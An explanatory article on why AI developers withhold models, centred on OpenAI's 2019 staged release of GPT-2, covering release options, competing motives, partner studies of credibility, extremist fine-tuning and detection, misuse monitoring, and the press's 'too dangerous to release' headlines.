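# AI developers withholding models, from the staged release of GPT-2 to the delayed chatbots

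## What does it mean to withhold an AI model, and what motives could explain it?

An AI developer withholds a model when it finishes the model but decides not to release it to the public, either temporarily or permanently. The practice became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating program, and kept the full version back for fear of misuse. The best-known later cases are the chatbots that Google and Anthropic had built but not opened to the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers still withhold models, and many large ones now publish safety policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that crossing a high threshold may mean no public release at all, and gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted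 over cybersecurity concerns.

Observers have explained these decisions in three ways. Some believe the developer when it says it is being cautious, some think it wants attention, and others think it is protecting its business. Outsiders see much the same thing in each case, a model that few people or none can use, so the details of what the developer withheld and what it released matter for judging its motive.

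### What a developer can publish

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which the developer tunes by running the program on training text. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and the largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. The file of tuned numbers is called the model's weights. A developer can publish or withhold the weights, as well as a technical paper, samples of the model's output, the training code and the dataset.

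Outsiders learn the least from samples, because the developer picks them. They show what the model can do at its best but not how often it fails. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) mentions systems whose developers showed only animals or human silhouettes, which is too little to judge a system's biases. A paper is more useful, at least to groups with the money and skill to attempt a replication, which means training a model of similar size and ability from the published description. The training code and dataset remove much of the guesswork, and the dataset also lets researchers look for bias in what the model learned from. Without code and data, users cannot reproduce a model from scratch, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, and can at best build a similar one.

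The weights matter most. They are the finished product of training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anyone with the weights can run the model in private, retrain it for a new purpose or strip out its safeguards. The developer cannot recall them after release, because hosting sites can take down their own copies but not the copies people have already downloaded.

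Publishing a model's weights doesn't always make it usable, though. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta offers for download, takes at least eight specialised Nvidia processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. A graduate student who downloads the model may still have to rent computers to run it.

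Who gains from a publication depends on what it includes. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that people gain most when they can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. An unskilled fraudster gains little from a paper without code but a great deal from an easy-to-use tool, while an expert rival may need only the paper.

What OpenAI withheld with GPT-2 fits a worry about misuse somewhat better than a fear of rivals. It published the paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text from it, but kept back the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that some researchers could reproduce the results. Withholding these materials would therefore hinder low-skilled misusers more than a competing laboratory.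 The fit is loose, however. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons for withholding training code and technical papers, and a developer need not say which of them weighed most.

### From fully closed to fully open

Surveying generative systems that developers had made known between 2018 and 2022, Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient with six levels. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which other people's software sends requests to the model.)

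| Level | What people outside get | Solaiman's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though the developer may announce that the system exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The system in steps over a set period, with time to study harms between steps | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use of the model through a website or application | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Use of the model from one's own software, sometimes with the option of retraining it | GPT-3 |
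| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Staged release differs from the other levels in this list because it is a timetable, while they describe what the public has at a given moment. The term's meaning has also changed. OpenAI defined it in 2019 as the gradual release of a family of models over time, and began with the smallest, which limited how capable a model the public had at each stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for giving a model to progressively larger groups of people, which limits who can use the model but not how capable it is.

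The most important distinction in practice is whether people use a model on the developer's servers or download it. Website and API access are both hosted access in the broad sense: people use the model while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can monitor users, update its filters or cut users off. As Zhang stresses, it can do none of these after a download. A developer unsure of the danger therefore has a cautious reason to begin with hosted access, since it can publish the weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. It also has a commercial reason, since it can charge for every request. Hosted access does not always keep the weights private, however. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, this way, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

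Solaiman found that closed and limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. This pattern could reflect the greater risk of powerful models or, equally, who can afford to build them. The release record alone is not enough to separate the two explanations.

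### Publishing habits before 2019

Withholding looked strange in 2019 because machine-learning researchers expected openness of one another. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) cite the backlash against the paywalled journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* and leading conferences' move to demand code and datasets. Even then, these publication norms, the shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom, had limits. Few laboratories always published systems that others could run, and papers often lacked the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication. Whittlestone and Ovadya attribute such choices largely to practical and commercial reasons. GPT-2 stood out among these cases because OpenAI gave danger as the reason for withholding it.

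The idea was about a year old when OpenAI announced GPT-2. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) urged the field to experiment with new models of openness and to learn from other sciences. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei are named on both that report and the GPT-2 announcement. In its Charter, a statement of principles issued in 2018, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI work but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It promised to share more safety, policy and standards research as that happened.

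The Charter line is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent the rationale for the occasion, but much weaker evidence of the motive behind any particular decision. It gives outsiders no way to tell a security concern from a business one, and a company that wanted to stop publishing for commercial reasons could cite it just as easily.

Other fields had older rules for disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in software usually tells the vendor first and the public later. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), which advises researchers on the security of language technology, recommends contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. The delay gives programmers time to write a patch, often within weeks, and users time to install it, after which the published flaw is of little use to an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that biology is more secretive because some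 viruses, including HIV, resist every attempt at a vaccine, so knowledge of how to make such a pathogen may help an attacker without helping anyone defend against it. Biologists also have specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk, so individual laboratories do not have to judge alone.

OpenAI called its GPT-2 policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. The comparison is weak because a vendor can often fix a software flaw with a patch, but has no similar fix for the public's readiness to believe a forged news article. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software, which is an argument for more restraint. AI developers also had no equivalent of biology's outside bodies, and Solaiman still found none in 2023, so the company that stands to profit from the decision also makes it. Google,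 for example, wrote in 2019, in a passage that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, that it generally shares its research but first reviews the potential for abuse.

### Three readings of the same act

One possible motive is caution, meaning that the developer withheld its model mainly to prevent harm. If so, one would expect the developer to have identified particular harms before deciding, let qualified outsiders examine them, and relaxed the restriction as evidence came in.

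On the hype reading, the developer held the model back, or called it dangerous, mainly to get attention. If so, one would expect a prominent announcement, striking samples, a vague account of the danger, and little access for anyone who might dispute it. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, came close to this reading in February 2019 when he suggested, as Whittlestone and Ovadya report, that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous media strategy.

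The competitive explanation is that the developer was mainly protecting a business, a brand or a lead over rivals. Such a developer would have little reason to announce the model, would have good reason to keep the method secret along with the weights, and would release the model when a competitor forced it to. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that interested parties could use talk of "alternative release strategies" as a pretence for suppressing information to protect their finances.

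Lipton's two charges are separate, because a futile act can be sincere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model on the observation that withholding delays only those who have no other route to a similar system. A state agency may steal the weights or use a foreign equivalent, while a volunteer who maintains public software has to wait. In Commey's baseline, a well-resourced attacker needs an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, and an ordinary defender needs 1.43. These figures are assumed rather than measured, but they show how a sincere attempt at caution could delay defenders longer than attackers.

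Commey also writes down what a private laboratory would try to maximise:

U(r) = π(r) − χJ(r)

Here r is the release policy, π(r) is the profit it brings, J(r) is the total harm to be expected from it (with later harm counting for less), and χ is the share of that harm which the laboratory treats as its own loss. A laboratory that cares only about money has a χ of zero. Comparing the two policies, it withholds whenever

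χ × (extra harm from release) > (extra profit from release).

If release would bring in $10 million more than withholding but do $40 million more harm, the laboratory withholds only if χ, the weight it gives harm relative to profit, is above one quarter. An observer who sees it withhold can then infer that it cares about harm at least that much. If withholding is both less harmful and more profitable, the threshold is negative and the laboratory withholds even with a χ of zero, so the observer can't tell from the decision whether it cares about harm.

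Several readings can therefore be true at once. Publicity and a protected lead both count as profit in the formula, and a developer can worry about misuse while also being pleased with the headlines and glad to keep its method from rivals. The dispute is over which motive was the main one, meaning which would have led the developer to withhold the model without the others.

### Four questions to ask of each case

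If nobody outside the developer can test a withheld model, the claim that it is dangerous rests on the developer's word. Hosted access lets outsiders enter text and see the output, and an API lets them test more systematically. EleutherAI, a research collective, used its testing software through OpenAI's API to determine the sizes of the GPT-3 models, whose weights OpenAI had kept. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Outsiders who confirm a danger therefore answer the charge that the developer was hyping the model, while those who find none weaken the developer's claim without disproving it.

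Because of the inequality above, it matters what a developer gives up by withholding a model. A developer with a product ready to sell loses revenue and users by waiting, whereas one with nothing to sell may lose only some goodwill among researchers. An act is stronger evidence of intent if a less scrupulous developer would have found the sacrifice too great, which is the core of the theory of costly signals.

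A developer's statements at the time of a decision are a better guide to its motives than its later ones. In 2019 OpenAI wrote of its GPT-2 policy that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear of releasing the weights "a misplaced worry" and credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. Both statements may be honest, but the later one comes from a chief executive who knows how things turned out and whose company now sells what it deploys. A document written before the decision, such as the Charter, is better evidence than either.

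The remaining question is what the developer did once a rival released something similar. Releasing its own model at that point may be a response to competition, but it can also be consistent with caution, because a model adds less harm when people can already get its equal elsewhere. OpenAI listed the likelihood of replication among its reasons for releasing a larger GPT-2 in May 2019. A developer that continues to withhold its model may be protecting a trade secret, or it may be following the advice of Shevlane and Dafoe, who tell researchers to disregard what others are about to publish and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A developer that responds to a rival's product with its own paid service, but still keeps the weights and method to itself, has shown that it wanted customers. Evidence of whether it had also feared the model must come from what it said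 and did before the rival's release.

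## How did OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 work, and what did it find?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version and ending with the full model, which it had at first refused to publish. Meanwhile, it gave a few research groups access to the larger versions and watched for signs of misuse. Much of the early evidence about GPT-2's dangers comes from this work, which OpenAI did itself or arranged.

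### What GPT-2 could and could not do

Given some text, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a whole text x, made up of the words s₁ to sₙ, as a product of such predictions:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

To write, the program picks a word using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI trained it on WebText, a collection of about 8 million web pages. To avoid the gibberish on much of the web, OpenAI included only pages linked in posts that scored at least three on the discussion site Reddit.

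The researchers suspected that a model good enough at predicting varied web text would also learn to translate, summarize, and answer questions, because web pages contain examples of all three. They were partly right. GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight word-prediction datasets without training on any of them. It also scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking for the meaning of ambiguous sentences. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

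GPT-2 was poor at most practical tasks. Its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the same article, and they confused details such as how many cars had crashed. It translated English into French slightly worse than a program that replaces each word using a dictionary. It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could look things up. OpenAI also admitted in its announcement that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit. OpenAI had chosen the published samples by hand.

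These failings matter less to someone writing false news stories than to an honest user. The forger needs fluent text on the right subject, but it doesn't have to be accurate, and bad drafts can be thrown away. GPT-2's poor test scores are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had nothing to worry about.

### What OpenAI feared in February

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It named four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It added that there might be others it could not foresee. OpenAI came closest to demonstrating a misuse when it retrained a version of GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, which could then write a review to match a chosen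 star rating, but it only predicted the others.

OpenAI's claims for the policy were more modest than the headlines that followed. It admitted that the decision might be wrong, and said that withholding the model would initially limit how many organisations could publish something similar and would give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, adds that OpenAI had been unsure how to characterise the risk of disinformation and had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish comparable systems.

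### The four releases

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of WebText, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A six-month report and a template for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector and an updated report |

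Some accounts list the two smallest models at 117 million and 345 million parameters. These are the same models, but OpenAI miscounted the parameters at first, as it explains in the notes to its published GPT-2 code. The original paper likewise lists 762 million for the third model and 1,542 million for the largest, which OpenAI later revised to 774 million and 1,558 million.

In its February announcement, OpenAI said that it was not releasing the trained model and would discuss the policy publicly again in six months. Solaiman and colleagues describe February as the first stage of a staged release, but the announcement contains no such plan. OpenAI defined "staged release" and said it would use the method in May, which is when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) dates the change of stance. The schedule of gradual releases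 is some of the better evidence that OpenAI withheld the model out of caution, but it became public three months after the decision to withhold. OpenAI may still have intended to release the rest all along.

In May OpenAI argued that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one, and that many others could already train an equally capable model. It listed factors it had considered, including how easily people of different skill levels could get coherent text from each model, how much human help the model needed, and how much people wanted to use it for beneficial purposes. It did not say how it weighed these factors or what finding would have made it stop.

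The reasoning behind the August release is harder to follow. OpenAI released a model twice as large as the last, even though it reported that software had difficulty detecting GPT-2's text and that readers found the text almost as convincing as real journalism. It also said that research on how easily such text convinces people had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In favor of release, people had already built useful applications from the smaller versions, including tools for completing computer code and correcting grammar, and there was no visible misuse. OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It left open the possibility that a partner's findings or malicious use of the new model could delay the last release.

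By November other developers had published larger language models. OpenAI said it was finishing the staged release anyway to give the field one complete example to learn from, and that the full model would help researchers detect its output. Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already out, and OpenAI cited this more directly than any other study result as a reason for release.

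By that argument, once a developer has released a fairly capable model, the next one up adds little danger by comparison, and smaller steps are easier to justify. A developer could therefore reach the most dangerous model without ever taking a step that looked large. Comparing each model with the one released before it is still the right way to decide what to do next, but it doesn't show that the whole sequence was safe. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and they call for principled frameworks for doing so.

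### Who could study the withheld versions

From May OpenAI shared the larger models with partners, and by August it had named four. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's output after someone retrained the model on specialised text. Each partner received the model, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both.

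Under the agreement, partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research, could not pass it on, and had to report progress every four weeks. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Partners had unlimited liability, while OpenAI's was small.

Outsiders could therefore test the claim that the model was dangerous, but OpenAI chose them and had a say in what they published. One of the Cornell papers also had an OpenAI employee, Miles Brundage, among its three authors. These ties don't make the results wrong, and several results were inconvenient for a company preparing to release the model. But a researcher who thought the danger was imaginary had no guaranteed way to examine the full model before November.

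### Did readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first compared GPT-2's writing with the *New York Times*. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a real article and had it write the rest. Each model size produced 20 versions, and they kept the three or four most readable, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged the machine-written articles credible, compared with 83% for the real articles. By November Solaiman and colleagues had broken the results down by model size, reporting about 66% for the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% for the two larger ones. They call the larger models' results statistically similar to those for the real articles.

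*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the published version of the research, reports in its methods appendix that only 125 people read each text in the first round, in July 2019. With so few readers, a figure of 72% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the gap between GPT-2 and the *Times* could be considerably wider or narrower than it looks.

Choosing the best samples also hides how often the model fails. Kreps and McCain reported a second study in October 2019. For this one, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar clutter, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a website that pays people for small online tasks) read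 one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

| Model | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The 355-million model did significantly worse than the other two, but the difference between the two largest could have been due to chance. At its best, the full model may still have been more convincing, since 19 of its 200 readers gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. Kreps and McCain reported no score for a genuine article in this survey, so the survey compares the models with one another but doesn't show how close any of them came to real news.

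OpenAI used this result in November to justify releasing the full model, and it supports that release reasonably well. Credibility rose by 0.65 points between the 355-million and 774-million-parameter models, but by only 0.19 between the 774-million model and the full one. OpenAI had already released the 774-million model in August, before it had these scores.

In the comments readers left, one person noticed that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. Others found their stories well researched, or believed them because the events sounded like something President Trump would do. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the text. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers often explained away the inaccuracies they noticed, and cared more about whether a story seemed plausible than whether it was accurate. That may be why the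 larger models' greater accuracy raised their overall scores so little.

Kreps and McCain wanted to learn whether machine-written text could sway opinion on foreign policy, as they explained in a *Foreign Affairs* article that also appeared in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*. The full research, published as Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), found that people were largely unable to tell machine-written from human-written text, but that reading the machine-written text did little to change their views on policy. This weakens the fear that fake articles will persuade people. In *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, a summary of the work for Brookings, Kreps and McCain point out that propagandists often have other aims. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation around the 2016 American election, wanted to entrench existing attitudes, and another tactic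 is to produce so much noise that people stop listening. A survey in which each person reads a single story cannot measure either effect.

### Could extremists retrain it?

The Middlebury researchers asked whether an extremist group could use GPT-2 to write propaganda by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. They fine-tuned a separate model on each of four sets. The white-supremacist set contained manifestos by five men who had carried out or attempted mass shootings, and the jihadist set contained speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The anarchist set contained a book and 22 issues of a magazine, and the Marxist-Leninist set contained works by Lenin, Mao and others. The researchers then used each model to generate about 50 passages on the greatest danger facing the world.

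There is no standard measure of how faithful a text is to an ideology, so the researchers compared characteristic vocabulary and checked whether an algorithm would group the passages by topic. The models' vocabulary shifted quickly towards that of the source texts, and the passages fell into clear clusters. The output sometimes strayed from the intended ideology. For example, the white-supremacist model produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them.

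The experiment showed that the misuse was possible with a modest amount of text, but not that the output would recruit anyone or help a group more than reposting the original manifestos. The researchers thought the main advantage would be volume, since extremists who flood comment threads need text that roughly fits the conversation and varies between posts. OpenAI listed the Middlebury result in its November announcement and published the full model's weights anyway.

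### Could software catch it?

OpenAI built several detectors, and tested them on equal numbers of real and machine-written texts, so that guessing would be right half the time. The simplest counted words and pairs of words and learned which counts were typical of GPT-2. Its accuracy depended on the model's size and also on how the model picked its words:

- When GPT-2 drew from all possible next words according to their probabilities, the simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest.
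- When GPT-2 drew only from the 40 most likely words, the detector was right 97% of the time for the smallest model and 93% for the largest.

Preventing a model from choosing unlikely words leaves a statistical trace in its text that software can detect. But Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ippolito and others in which this restriction made the text harder for readers to identify as machine-written, presumably because it contained fewer strange words. Paid online workers did no better than chance, though students who had first gone through examples together did much better. The Cornell readers came from the same website as those workers, so they may have been easier to fool than people with some practice.

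Another of OpenAI's methods used GPT-2 itself to detect its output. GPT-2 can assign a probability to any text, whoever wrote it, and its own writing tends to score differently from a person's. When GPT-2 had chosen each word from the 40 most likely, a simple cut-off on that probability identified its text with 83 to 85% accuracy, which was worse than counting words. OpenAI made its best detector by further training RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text, on samples of GPT-2's writing. This detector identified the full model's output with about 95% accuracy, although it needed roughly 70 words to pass 90%. Some versions fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when GPT-2 had picked words differently in the test texts than in the training texts.

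An accuracy of 95% is too low for a social network. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and that the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five of every six flagged posts would be written by people. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99%. At 99.9%, about one in eleven flagged posts in this example would be written by a person.

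Fine-tuning made GPT-2's text harder to detect. The simple approach's accuracy fell to 76% on a version that OpenAI had retrained on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury group tried a detector based on Grover, a model that academic researchers had built to write and recognise fake news (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). In a small test, it missed most of the retrained models' propaganda but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The researchers saw some value in such a detector, which would be useless against a single article but quite good at exposing a campaign. For example, a detector that catches only 2% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags one human post in 10,000 would flag about 20 posts in a network of accounts with 1,000 machine-written posts, and most likely none in 1,000 posts by people.

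The detection results also bear on OpenAI's claim that releasing the full model would help defenders. Detectors trained on a large model's output worked well on text from smaller models, but those trained on a small model's output worked much less well on text from larger ones, so researchers did need text from the largest model. OpenAI had already given them that in May, however, when it published about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling method. Releasing the weights also let researchers study fine-tuned versions, whose output was the hardest to detect. Attackers could study them too, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector would also help attackers evade it.

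### Looking for misuse

OpenAI sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier covered people with little skill, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of the internet trolls who taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post offensive messages on Twitter. The middle tier covered competent programmers able to build something like a spam tool. The top tier covered advanced persistent threats, the security term for well-funded, highly skilled groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for governments.

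OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and by consulting security experts and defence and intelligence officials. It found people discussing misuse, including a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had carried one out. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by the May release. In the months before November, OpenAI saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but did not see anyone writing code for it.

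Solaiman and colleagues believe that media attention after the February announcement prompted the discussion. If so, publicising the danger drew the attention of the kind of people OpenAI was worried about, which would not have happened if OpenAI had quietly decided not to publish. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the forum users had tried the small model and found it disappointing.

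OpenAI summed up in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". How much this is worth depends on how likely the monitoring was to notice misuse if it happened. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that a given group is misusing the model, and d the chance that monitoring would reveal it if it were. After a search that finds nothing, the chance becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

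Suppose the chance that a group is misusing GPT-2 is 50% before anyone searches for evidence. If the group is made up of amateurs who plan in public, a search might have an 80% chance of detecting misuse, so finding nothing would lower the chance of misuse to about 17%. If the group is a government agency that never posts on forums, a search might have only a 5% chance of detecting misuse, and finding nothing would leave the chance at about 49%. These numbers are made up, but OpenAI described the same contrast. It judged that the most capable groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 and were also the hardest to observe, and it said it could not devote significant resources to tracking them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, though not necessarily for anything harmful.

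So the finding is decent evidence that amateurs were not yet using GPT-2 on any scale, but very weak evidence about states and organised criminals. This gap matters less for the decision to release than one might expect, because the attackers OpenAI could watch were those of low and middling skill, the same group it thought its staged release mainly affected. The best-resourced attackers could build their own version.

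The monitoring is less useful for judging whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model. The public did not have the full model until November, and by then it had had the 774-million-parameter version for less than three months. If nobody misused GPT-2 in that time, withholding the larger versions may have worked, or the danger may have been small all along, and a search of forums can't distinguish between the two. OpenAI also searched mainly for people discussing misuse or sharing tools for it, so a spammer who posted GPT-2's text without discussing it would have left little to find.

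*Machine-Made Media* (2023) applied a detector to articles from 3,074 news websites and classified 1.07% of those published in January 2022 as machine-written, or 12,984 out of about 1.2 million. The average share was higher on mainstream sites (0.88%) than on sites known for misinformation (0.39%). Two years after anyone could download the full GPT-2, machine-written articles were still rare on misinformation sites, the first place to look given OpenAI's fears. At such low rates, however, a detector's false alarms can make up much of the total. The count also leaves out social media and email, where three of the four misuses that OpenAI named in February would mostly take place. The misinformation sites' share rose markedly during 2022 and 2023, when much stronger models than GPT-2 were available.

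## Why did the press call GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and why did researchers call that hype?

Within a day of OpenAI's announcement, newspapers reported that GPT-2's creators thought it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI had not written that, but it had briefed reporters beforehand and let some of them try the model. Many researchers concluded that it had wanted the headlines.

### What OpenAI gave reporters

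OpenAI emailed the news to selected journalists under an embargo, meaning they agreed not to publish before a set time. The Next Web, a technology news site, considers this normal practice. An embargo gives reporters time to prepare, but it also makes their stories come out together, and on 14 February many articles about GPT-2 appeared alongside OpenAI's post.

At least two outlets tested GPT-2 with their own prompts. Wired entered only the words "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" and got a political conspiracy theory, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). The Guardian entered the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and GPT-2 continued it plausibly, as BetaNews reported in *Fake news*. IFLScience describes another Guardian test, in which GPT-2 wrote a believable but false story about Brexit that included quotations.

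These trials are better evidence than the samples OpenAI picked by hand, because the reporters chose the prompts. A few prompts were enough to show that GPT-2 could write plausible falsehoods, but not how much it would help a propagandist or whether other laboratories' models could do the same. Most reporters had no way to find out before the embargo ended.

OpenAI's staff also talked about the danger in interviews, though they hedged. David Luan, its vice president of engineering, told Wired that someone with malicious intent might be able to generate "high quality fake news". ZME Science quoted Jack Clark, its policy director, as saying that testing had quickly shown how easy it was to produce "malicious-esque content". Clark also told reporters that OpenAI had to "prod" a model to learn what it could do, and that many people outside OpenAI were better at imagining malicious uses. A reporter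 could fairly conclude from these remarks that OpenAI was worried, but it is harder to find in them a claim that OpenAI knew GPT-2 was dangerous.

### How the wording changed

OpenAI's post gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for not releasing the trained model. Neither the post nor the update OpenAI added in May contains the phrase "too dangerous to release". The earliest dated example is from the Guardian on 14 February, in the headline of Hern's *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release* (2019), which ended with "say creators". Another outlet may have used the phrase at the same moment, because the embargo let many stories out at once.

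Other outlets soon dropped the Guardian's "may be". The next day, the Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), which opened by stating that the creators considered the software too dangerous to make public. But in the passages the article quoted, OpenAI mentioned only concerns and the release of a smaller version. Wired's headline, "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", stated the danger as a fact, without attributing the claim to the creators. Sebastian Ruder, a language-technology researcher, called such headlines fear-mongering in his newsletter (Ruder, *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*).

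Other headlines changed the meaning in smaller ways. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019) put the phrase in quotation marks, so a reader could easily take it for OpenAI's own. On 17 February TechCrunch wrote in a headline that the generator was "considered" too dangerous, without saying by whom. Bailey reproduces the headline in *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good*. The BBC's headline, *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI* (Lee, 2019), applied "malicious" to the program, whereas OpenAI had used the word for what people might do with GPT-2.

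According to The Next Web, OpenAI later said that it withheld GPT-2 because it wasn't completely sure the model was safe, and that it hadn't meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. It said its concern was more with text generators in general. A developer needs evidence of harm to know that a model is dangerous, but it can be unsure of a model's safety simply because nobody has examined it closely enough.

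Still, the headlines had some basis. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse, so it had judged the risk of release too great, at least for the time being. The headlines left out that this judgment was provisional, that OpenAI had doubts about its decision, and that anyone could download a smaller version on the day of the announcement.

The Next Web blames both OpenAI and the press. About half of OpenAI's briefing email concerned GPT-2 and half concerned the ethics of releasing AI models in general, so it was easy to mistake the general worry for a finding about this model. Journalists then wrote mostly careful articles, but the headlines were careless. The Next Web's own first report was titled *OpenAI’s new language bot is scary good at predicting text* (2019), with "perhaps too good" after a dash. When OpenAI later released an updated version, a writer for the site tried it and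 was "legitimately terrified". The writer was reacting to the program itself, so OpenAI's briefing can't fully explain the alarm.

According to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, people had also become more aware of "deepfakes" (computer-made images and videos of things that never happened) in the months before February. Reporters could describe GPT-2 as deepfakes for text, and readers would understand why someone might not want to publish it.

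### Was it new enough to be news?

Zachary Lipton set out the case against OpenAI a few days after the announcement, in a blog post that Zeus News carries. He pointed out that researchers had spent the previous year training ever larger language models, the best known being ELMo, from the AllenNLP group, and Google's BERT. OpenAI had done the same with a bigger model and a new dataset, and he called its results "interesting but not surprising". He would have expected any of dozens of equally strong laboratories to produce something similar within a month or two.

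Lipton was right that the method was not new. OpenAI itself described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. But a familiar method can still produce a new ability, and Lipton agreed that GPT-2's samples stayed coherent for longer than those of earlier models.

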